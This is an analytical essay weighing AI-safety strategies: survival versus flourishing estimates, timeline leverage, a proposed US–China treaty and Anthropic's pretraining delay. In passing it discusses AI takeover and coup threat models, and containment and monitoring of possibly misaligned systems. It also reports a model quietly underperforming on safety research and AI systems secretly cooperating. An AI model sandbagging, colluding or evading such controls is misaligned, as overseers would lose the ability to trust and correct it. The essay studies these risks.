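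Advanced AI would create new ways for the future to go wrong. Digital minds might come to vastly outnumber biological people. Treating them as property could leave most of the beings in existence with much worse lives than they might have had, but giving each of them a vote could soon let them outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values matter in their own right. Theories of wellbeing that now have similar practical implications would also start to conflict. For example, a civilisation that could design minds might fill the galaxy with beings in constant bliss who have no friends, knowledge or autonomy. That future would be superb if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if friendship, knowledge and autonomy are essential to a good life.

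One mistake can do this much damage if the value of the future is more like a product of several factors than a sum. Suppose five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average of each factor is 0.5, but the average of their product is about 0.03. The best one in a thousand futures score at least 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% as much as a future at that threshold. With four factors, the same calculation gives about 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer this as a toy model, and nobody knows how many factors there are or how independent they would be.

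The most disputable part of the argument is its measure of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse define quantities of value through gambles, so a future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who gives a typical surviving future that value must therefore prefer a gamble with an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. If the typical future looks anything like the common-sense utopia, I suspect few people would prefer that gamble.

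MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and they distinguish what one should hope for from what one may choose on other people's behalf. They also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy" once spelled out. If value grows in proportion to resources, for example, a near-best future has to use almost all accessible resources for one very specific purpose. But someone who rejects the gamble should set *F* higher. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 50%, the ratio is 4 instead of 36.

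Even if few possible futures are near-best, people might reach one by aiming for it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists three ways to reach a near-best future. Most people might come to hold the right moral view and act on it. A minority might do so and get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else. Or a wide range of futures might be near-best. If any of these is likely, work on flourishing can add little beyond what survival would bring. MacAskill thinks a surviving civilisation is unlikely to reach a near-best future by default.

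### Worlds that need saving

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell also argue that a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run, so its future may not be very valuable even if catastrophe is prevented. This weakens the case for preventing catastrophe in a rough transition.

An example in Forethought's supplement has two equally likely possibilities. If the world is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and flourishing is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and flourishing is 1%. The average risk is 20% and average flourishing is 10%, as in the 36-to-1 comparison. But if an effort averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the rescued future is worth only 1.9% on average. Eliminating the risk in both worlds would gain 0.38 points of value, about a fifth of the 2 points calculated from the averages.

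The correlation could also run the other way. If great intelligence requires very little computing power, AI takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that avoids it could also do more with the same resources. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably the weaker of the two, but say this is debatable.

The example also assumes that preventing a catastrophe leaves the badly run world as it was. That is reasonable if a technical fix happens to work at the last minute, but less so if governance prevents the catastrophe by getting rival governments to cooperate or making companies answer to the public, because those changes could also make the world better run afterwards.

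### Flourishing may be harder to change

MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position. He and Trammell guess that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large as the shortfall in survival, and that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these ranges favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They conclude, much more cautiously, that the two are at least roughly comparable in value. The caution makes sense, because someone with the less extreme figures of 65% for survival and 50% for flourishing would get a factor of about 0.2 to 19.

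Forethought expects work on flourishing to be harder than work on preventing catastrophe. Most people already want to survive, so a campaigner against catastrophe mainly has to show them the danger. Few people care who will own distant star systems, and some would lose money if AI systems gained rights. Many of the questions will also arise late in the transition, when AI can do much of the thinking and early plans may be irrelevant. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that space governance in particular has looked very intractable.

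MacAskill and Trammell counter with the history of work on AI takeover. A decade ago they were sceptical of it themselves, and there was almost nowhere to do it outside the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Research, progress in AI and new organisations then made it tractable. This precedent is encouraging, but the change took years, and they acknowledge that work on flourishing might not pay off before superintelligence arrives. They think the most neglected parts of that work are more promising if AGI is at least three years away. If superintelligence arrives within a year, to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, much of the work would come too late.

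MacAskill also leaves open the possibility that every future is either near-best, with more than 90% of the achievable value, or nearly worthless, with less than 1%. In that case, making a mediocre future somewhat better would gain almost nothing, and an effort would matter only if it could make the future near-best.

Suppose five decisions each have an even chance of going right, and the future is near-best only if all five do. If the decisions are independent, the chance of that is about 3%. Guaranteeing that one decision goes right raises the chance to only about 6%, because any of the other four can still go wrong. If the five decisions instead always go right or wrong together, the chance of a near-best future is 50%, even though no single decision is more likely to go right.

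MacAskill points out an uncomfortable implication of this kind of arithmetic, which is that one decision-maker who might get everything right can be better than many who will each get something wrong. He then gives reasons not to seek such power, including that people who gain it may behave less nobly than they expected. It is safer to use the arithmetic to improve something that affects all five decisions, such as the quality of public debate.

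### Governance for a smooth transition

MacAskill's list begins with preventing autocracy. Rulers have always needed other people to work and fight for them, and AI could end that need. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* notes that whoever can spend the most on running AI will also have more intelligence available than anyone else.

MacAskill uses an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a particular leader instead of to an institution. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find. Or a small group could keep the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design to itself. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and limiting even senior executives' access to them. Armed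 forces could buy AI from several companies, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. None of the three routes requires misaligned AI, so the risk is as relevant to an optimist like Shah as to anyone else.

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them, to avoid locking in bad decisions. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

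Expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet understands, such as what rights to give AI systems or how to divide up resources in space, but they are much less suitable for a ban on engineered pathogens, which has to last.

The third kind of work protects public reasoning. AI could overwhelm people with persuasive falsehoods, or help them check facts, forecast the effects of policies and notice their own mistakes. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. Governments may be especially slow to use it because of procurement rules and privacy worries. He suggests that an independent agency could rate AI models on how well they help users form accurate beliefs. According to Wiblin's summary of a later interview, MacAskill now considers shaping the character of AI systems the most underrated way to improve the future, and would like these systems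 to encourage reflection without promoting one moral view.

Some of these aims conflict with plans to prevent takeover. Putting all superintelligence research into a single project might make it easier to control, but it would also concentrate power. Restricting the use of helpful AI systems in case they secretly cooperate with misaligned ones would deprive people of good advice. An AI system with strong moral views may be harder to correct. MIRI's proposed halt could also lock in a bad regime. MacAskill hasn't examined his proposals in depth and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

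### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

People who favour preparing for the earliest dates often argue that takeover is more likely if advanced AI arrives soon, and that few others are working on that possibility. This is a version of the pessimist's argument that governance has more to gain the rougher the transition is. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) tests the argument for early preparation by comparing worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two authors call themselves Mia and Will.

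They ask about *leverage*, the expected impact of an effort if a particular scenario is the real one. How likely each scenario is comes in separately. They divide impact into two kinds:

- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the probability of AI takeover, multiplied by the expected value of a future without takeover.
- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover.

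Preventing takeover and improving what follows resemble gains in *S* and *F*, but the two categories are divided differently. Here, a coup or a pandemic that kills everyone counts as lowering the value of a future without takeover.

Mia and Will expect a later transition to be smoother. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more factories. Improving software is the fastest of these, and AI will probably automate it first, so an early transition is likely to be abrupt. A later one would probably give institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems of roughly human level under close control. Researchers would also have 8 to 18 more years to study alignment. But today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values quite well, and a later kind of AI might not.

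A smoother transition doesn't necessarily lead to a better future. Mia and Will think China is more likely to lead in AI if the transition comes later, and they put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China wins outright. A later transition also means more years in which AI can help to make biological weapons or provoke a war but can't yet protect people from them.

Mia's estimate for concentration of power shows how these effects offset each other. She considers the chance that one country gains a decisive advantage over all others. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of this and China 10%. For 2035, the figures are 55% and 30%. If the United States wins, she puts the risk of a coup there at 22% in 2027 but only 10% in 2035. The total risk of fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is therefore

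$$0.85\times 0.22 + 0.10\times 0.50 \approx 24\%$$

in 2027, and

$$0.55\times 0.10 + 0.30\times 0.50 \approx 21\%$$

in 2035. The danger from an American coup falls by 13 points, and the danger from a Chinese victory rises by 10.

### The value of a future without takeover

The table gives both authors' estimates. Each probability assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the world has passed the tests in the rows above.

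| Probability of | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
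| **Multiplier on the value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Values are "good enough" if they would lead to a near-best future after enough careful thought. Failures of reflection include fixing values too early and falling for harmful ideas that spread easily. Failures of compromise happen when people with good values can't strike worthwhile bargains with everyone else.

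Mia and Will assume that passing all four tests guarantees a near-best future. They have no strong view on whether the true chance varies with the date, and if it doesn't, the assumption leaves the comparison between dates unchanged. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. With that correction, her 2035 future is worth 75% more than her 2045 one, not 93% more.)

Mia estimates the value of the future at 0.27 in 2035 and 0.21 in 2027, a ratio of about 1.29. Will's estimates are 0.068 and 0.044, a ratio of about 1.54. An effort that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 is therefore better aimed at 2027 only if it would cut the risk then by more than 1.29 points on Mia's estimates, or 1.54 on Will's.

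The rule treats the two dates as equally likely. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should halve the thresholds, and would then favour 2027 even if the effort achieved only about 0.65 or 0.77 points there.

Mia's and Will's estimates differ from each other far more than either person's estimates vary by date. For 2035, Mia's multiplier is four times Will's, so preventing takeover is worth four times as much on her figures. This is mainly because she thinks people with good enough values are over three times as likely to hold power as Will does. The disagreement matters little for choosing a date but a great deal for choosing between preventing takeover and improving what follows.

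### Who should prepare for which date

Mia and Will think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet the condition for favouring 2027. If the transition comes that soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars.

Funders should focus more on 2035. The effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible and supplies much of the money for this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. By then, funders might also be able to use large numbers of AI systems that can do research as well as humans. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more too, so each dollar might achieve less.

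When the note was written, its readers had nearly two years until the end of 2027. They now have about one, which strengthens its advice that only people who can start immediately should focus on the earliest date. Detailed plans that use existing techniques still make sense for 2027. Teaching high-school students about AI, or helping candidates for junior political office, would help only if there is more time.

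For trajectory impact, Mia and Will tentatively favour later dates, such as 2045, because avoiding takeover is more likely then. If the chance of avoiding it were 50% in 2027 and 80% in 2035, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.6 times as much in 2035. They are unsure whether people could make larger or smaller improvements at later dates. Researchers would understand the problems better, but today's AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project, especially a Chinese one.

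Preventing coups may be an exception to this advice. On Mia's figures, halving the risk of an American coup would remove about 9 percentage points of risk in 2027 but fewer than 3 in 2035. With the other rows of her table taken into account, the gain in 2027 is about 2.7 times as large as in 2035. To make up for that, the chance of avoiding takeover would have to be 2.7 times as high in 2035 as in 2027, which is impossible if the 2027 chance is above 37%. So someone who accepts Mia's figures and expects a fairly smooth transition even in 2027 should treat rules against AI-enabled coups as urgent.

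### How much the numbers can bear

Mia and Will present the estimates as rough. Mia calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about failures of reflection and compromise. Because early transitions seemed so chaotic, they had expected later ones to lead to better futures, until they considered how much more influence China might have by then. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make 2027 look best. They care more about the general point that the value of preventing takeover depends on what the future would be like without one.

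Their doubts matter because most of 2035's advantage comes from the least certain rows. The rows for concentration of power and other catastrophes together make Mia's 2035 future only 4% better than her 2027 one, and Will's 6% better. The rest comes from guesses about whose values will prevail and how well people will reflect on them. If those guesses were the same for both dates, the thresholds would fall from 29% and 54% to 4% and 6%, and almost any advantage in reducing risk would justify focusing on 2027.

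The calculation also assigns no value to a future under AI control. A rough spreadsheet model from a draft forum post drops that assumption. It compares a world where superintelligence arrives suddenly, one where AI safety research booms, and one where people achieve a particular goal of AI governance. Its inputs are how good the goals of a superintelligence and of future people would be, how much say people would keep, and how much the safety research or governance work would change each of these.

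In a simple version of such a model, the value of the future is the average quality of human and AI goals, weighted by each group's share of decisions. If human goals score 60% and AI goals 30%, governance that increases people's share of decisions from 20% to 70% raises the value of the future from 36% to 51%. If AI goals also score 60%, the same shift adds no value. The post's author thinks the future will probably be better than today whether or not efforts to steer AI's values succeed, but that a good outcome is much more likely if people make the effort.

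Even a small value for an AI-run future would affect the choice between targeting 2027 and 2035. If such a future were worth 0.03 on the scale of Will's multipliers, preventing takeover would gain 0.014 per unit of probability in 2027 and 0.038 in 2035. An effort would then have to cut the risk 2.7 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 to be worth targeting at 2027, compared with 1.54 times if an AI-run future is worth nothing.

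## A ten-year treaty and a six-week delay, valued by the same forecasters

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a treaty between the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence for ten years. The project is an American nonprofit best known for forecasting AI progress. In December, it forecast that a much smaller measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, would hold back dangerous AI by two or three days.

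Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and the plan's four other authors think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If the race to build it continues, they don't expect people to keep control of the AI. Even if a company aligned its AI, they think a tiny group, or possibly one person, would be in a position to take over the world.

### How the treaty would work

Plan A is a recommendation presented as a story, in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A doesn't predict that governments will do this, but it does try to predict what would follow if they did.

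Neither country trusts the other, so each needs to be able to catch the other cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how they could do this. The governments would order the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors would check that they did. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide easily, and inspectors could trace others through sales records. The project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could monitor the other's work. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

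Under the treaty, AI keeps improving, but more slowly, because both countries keep their systems below a shared capability limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI roughly matches the most brilliant humans. Guards and monitoring might contain such systems even if they were misaligned, but would not contain a superintelligence. The data centres' network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people.

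The proposal also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. A country that cheated would risk losing the computing power it had hoped to use.

The added years are mainly for alignment research. Billions of AI systems could do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on it before anyone built superintelligence. But these systems might do the research badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, so this is a practical problem. Plan A would therefore start by using untrusted AI systems to help develop trustworthy ones. Researchers would also read the systems' reasoning, which companies would in theory have less incentive to make unreadable if they were no longer racing.

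The years would also give people time to spread power more widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants AI companies to be more open and wants more companies and countries to share in the technology. In the scenario, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments pay everyone a dividend from the growth AI produces.

Plan A is meant to be reversible until about 2040. If people were then very certain that AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders continued to make policy. An AI system could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. But people might never be able to take that control back, so the plan depends on whether the previous decade's research justified their certainty.

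### The four alternatives

The authors compare Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond:

- **Plan B** is to sabotage China's AI projects to gain time.
- **Plan C** is to spend some of the American lead on safety.
- **Plan D** is to race at full speed.
- **Plan S** is to halt AI development indefinitely. The project's example is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI.

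Anthropic says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Plan C would gain at most about a year, even if it used up the whole lead.

According to a summary by the Japanese website Timewell, the forecasters give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and Plan D, the most likely, 25 to 50%. If these figures are right, 35 to 72% remains for Plans B, C and S and anything else. The forecasters' estimates of outcomes are less precise. They describe the chance that the current strategy leads to extinction or global dictatorship as scarily high, and one of them has written that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

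Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much detail. This makes the plans hard to compare. A year-by-year story exposes problems that a short list of principles can hide, so Plan A may look more fragile than its rivals only because it is more detailed.

Changing the default course has also become more urgent since July. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late, and even the technology for monitoring data centres might not be ready in time.

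AI Futures Project has adjusted its advice accordingly. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to begin with American regulation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, it would fall back on Plan B and develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

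### What one percentage point is worth

This example assumes a 5% risk of catastrophe under Plan A, which is not the project's estimate. The table shows how much the chance of survival rises when Plan A becomes one percentage point more likely, if the risk without Plan A is 10% or 70%.

| | 10% risk without Plan A | 70% risk without Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if Plan A happens | 5 points | 65 points |
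| Gain from raising its chance by one point | 0.05 points | 0.65 points |
| The same, if half of such treaties collapse and the old risk returns | 0.025 points | 0.325 points |
| The same, if Plan A lasts but only halves the risk | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |

With eight billion people alive, 0.05 points is four million lives in expectation and 0.65 points is 52 million, so one point is worth 13 times as much in the rough transition. That ratio falls to seven if Plan A halves the risk in both cases. This may be more realistic, since whatever makes the default course so dangerous would probably make Plan A more dangerous too.

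Plan A is worth a hundred times as much as a one-percentage-point increase in its probability. In the rough transition, Plan A is worth 65 points, so campaigners who raise its chance from 9% to 10% can claim credit for only 0.65 points. The default course already included the 9% chance, which was worth almost six points.

The effort needed to raise the chance of Plan A by one percentage point depends on where the true chance lies in the project's range. If each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, going from 3% to 4% takes almost four times as much effort as going from 15% to 16%.

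The gain from making Plan A more likely also depends on which plan becomes less likely. A percentage point of probability taken from a full-speed race with a 70% risk adds 0.65 points of survival, but one taken from Plan S adds nothing if Plan S is as safe as Plan A. Plan A could well draw probability from Plan S, because the two compete for many of the same supporters. Campaigning for either could also help both, by persuading people that the United States and China can make a deal at all.

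Plan A is meant to improve more than the odds of survival. Suppose the default risk is 10%, and Plan A lowers it to 5% and also raises flourishing from 50% to 55% by preventing a few people from taking control. The value of the future then rises from 45% to about 52%, whereas the lower risk alone would raise it only to 47.5%. So someone who expects a smooth transition might support Plan A mainly because it keeps a few people from taking control.

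### Ways the treaty could fail or do harm

The deal could collapse before anyone finishes the alignment research. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The risk of collapse is one reason the project wants to keep improving AI during the treaty. A country that waited 50 years would probably end up back in a race, having gained little from the wait.

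If the treaty collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed, because the countries would have more chips and better AI than when they started. Suppose half of such treaties collapse. If the default risk is 10%, Plan A does harm on average when a collapse raises the risk above 15%. If the default risk is 70%, Plan A is better than the default even if every collapse leads to catastrophe. Collapse is therefore a much stronger objection to Plan A for someone who expects a smooth transition.

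A stricter treaty could dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. If rebuilding them took 10 to 20 years, the treaty's collapse would be less dangerous, but a country that had secretly kept some chips would have a bigger advantage.

Even under Plan A, a country might secretly use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find. The project calculates that such a program would need more than a decade to produce runaway AI progress, though this depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a task every year, then after about six years the hidden chips could do what all of today's chips can do now. If efficiency instead grew by half each year, it would take just over ten years.

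Like MIRI's draft agreement, the treaty therefore has to slow research as well as count chips. Plan A would make AI research completely public, which should weaken the incentive to make discoveries, since competitors could copy them. It would also help outsiders notice danger, an advantage that Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums up as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But publishing a discovery also gives it to anyone with hidden chips. Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, has accepted that openness won't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

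Politics may be the largest obstacle. Alexander says the plan assumes that America makes only good decisions, while China behaves as expected. China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It is harder to see why the United States would agree. President Trump dislikes the idea of a slowdown and wants to beat China, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future*.

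A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a subtler political problem. A president who believed superintelligence was as dangerous as the project says would be unlikely to leave it to private companies and might nationalise them, while a president who didn't believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China. Plan A requires a government that takes the danger very seriously and still lets private companies build the technology. Such a government is possible, since governments regulate private nuclear power stations, but the project's low estimate of Plan A's chances seems reasonable.

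A slower transition would also delay AI's benefits. At the daily death toll that Bostrom's case against delay starts from, roughly 620 million people would die in ten years. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% would save 400 million people now alive in expectation, which is fewer than the delay would kill if AI could have saved all 620 million. If the default risk were 70%, Plan A would save 5.2 billion in expectation.

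The true loss from delay should be much smaller, because superintelligence wouldn't end all deaths the day it arrived and Plan A would allow very capable AI long before 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year. Alexander expects cancer cures by 2035 under the plan. Progress would be slow only compared with an uncontrolled race, and the scenario projects that even this pace would put most Americans out of paid work.

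An attempt at Plan A could do harm even if it failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that trying for the plan would not achieve the plan's goals and would destroy other things worth caring about. If a campaign that never produced a treaty left governments with wide powers over computing, that harm would count against the 0.05 or 0.65 points. Failure is the likely outcome at the project's odds, so a modest harm from failing could matter more than a large harm from succeeding.

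### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

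Amodei gave two main reasons for the pause in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model, and to make the model better aligned. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

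Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its research. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects including alignment.

Anthropic also promised to try a *waiting period* of 14 days between training a new frontier model and using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei proposed a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

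### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of such measures with a computer model of AI progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain its main inputs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The model tracks *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. They estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding by extrapolating the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers. As AI does more of the research, progress gets faster, which produces better AI that speeds up research further.

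The forecasters value a policy by estimating how much it changes the date when AI reaches a milestone. They are very uncertain about the speed of progress, so they make this estimate under a wide range of assumptions and report the median change. For Anthropic's pretraining delay, the median is two to three days. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic continued its research during the delay. Its staff can keep improving algorithms with existing models, then use those improvements when pretraining starts. The delay slows research mostly because a better model, which would have sped up the work, arrives later.

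A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the project's figure. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one. A 42-day delay would then lose about 42 × 0.06, or 2.5, days of progress. If the new model doubled the speed of research instead, the same delay would set research back 21 days. So a pretraining delay should matter more when each new model speeds up research more, which the project expects to happen soon.

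Waiting periods do better because each model helps to build the next, so a wait before using one model delays its successor, which then has its own waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
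|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months or more | Up to about 5 months | Not estimated |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that the waits apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one that has to wait.

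The same problem affects limits on pretraining in general. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models that predict text better than a common limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Developers can improve AI outside pretraining, and they can build very capable models that do badly on the chosen measure.

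### What the estimate may leave out

The two or three days measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. If the default risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, an extra 2.5 days lowers the risk by about 0.007 percentage points.

Anthropic's decision to move staff may be worth more. In the illustration based on Christiano's 2019 estimates, 10,000 person-years of work lower the risk from 10% to 5%. At that rate, 100 people doing alignment work for six weeks would lower it by about 0.006 points, roughly as much as the 2.5 days. If they stayed for a year, they would lower it by 0.05 points, seven times as much as the 2.5 days. This assumes that newcomers to alignment research are as productive as the average researcher, which is probably optimistic.

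Better security could also be worth more than the delay. Stolen weights could undo any later slowdown by Anthropic, as could the stolen training methods Christiano worries about. Outsiders could try to steal the weights in controlled tests before and after the security work to see whether it helped. METR's staff at Anthropic could report whether the company had met the standard it set for itself. The most informative evidence would come in January, when a second delay because Anthropic had missed its standard would show that the standard mattered more than the date.

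The delay might also influence Anthropic's competitors. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and others adopt them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

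An example is more persuasive when it requires a sacrifice. If the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only two or three days, its rivals may conclude that Anthropic gave up very little, though they may still notice that it released a model later and lost some sales.

A similar delay by a competitor that hadn't already planned one would be evidence that Anthropic's example had an effect. OpenAI's existing steps don't qualify. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had already forced the company to pause model training. Pachocki published his proposal for common limits on 22 November, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. The pause and the proposal suggest that OpenAI has its own reasons to consider slowing down, which makes an agreement more plausible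 but Anthropic's influence harder to detect.

The delay could be worth most as a step towards such an agreement. If the default risk is 70%, then on the assumptions above, 2.5 days would lower it by 0.05 percentage points. Making Plan A 0.08 percentage points more likely would lower the risk by as much, because each added point of likelihood lowers it by 0.65 points. So if the announcement made a treaty even slightly more likely, that effect could easily exceed the direct one.

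Anthropic's delay could also make a treaty less likely. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he said little about international coordination. Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees because he thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years. If politicians concluded from the delay that companies can pace themselves, they might see less need for a treaty. A fall of 0.08 points in the chance of Plan A would cancel the benefit of the 2.5 days.

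According to Fudan University, an earlier Anthropic report argued that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety goals, and that labs in several countries would have to stop together, with effective verification.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how one company's pause could lead to a wider one. The company would stop its research on making AI more capable, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite competitors to join, but resume if they didn't. Competitors would have a reason to respond because their decisions would determine how long the pause lasted. Anthropic instead tied its delay to a date and to its own standards, which gives competitors no comparable reason to respond.

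After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down, and that companies had to use the time to build serious controls. It would therefore be a sign of progress towards coordination if two or more companies accepted the same limit and outsiders could check it. For Plan A, the more important sign would be a response from China, such as a Chinese company delaying its next model or officials agreeing to discuss how each country could inspect the other's data centres.
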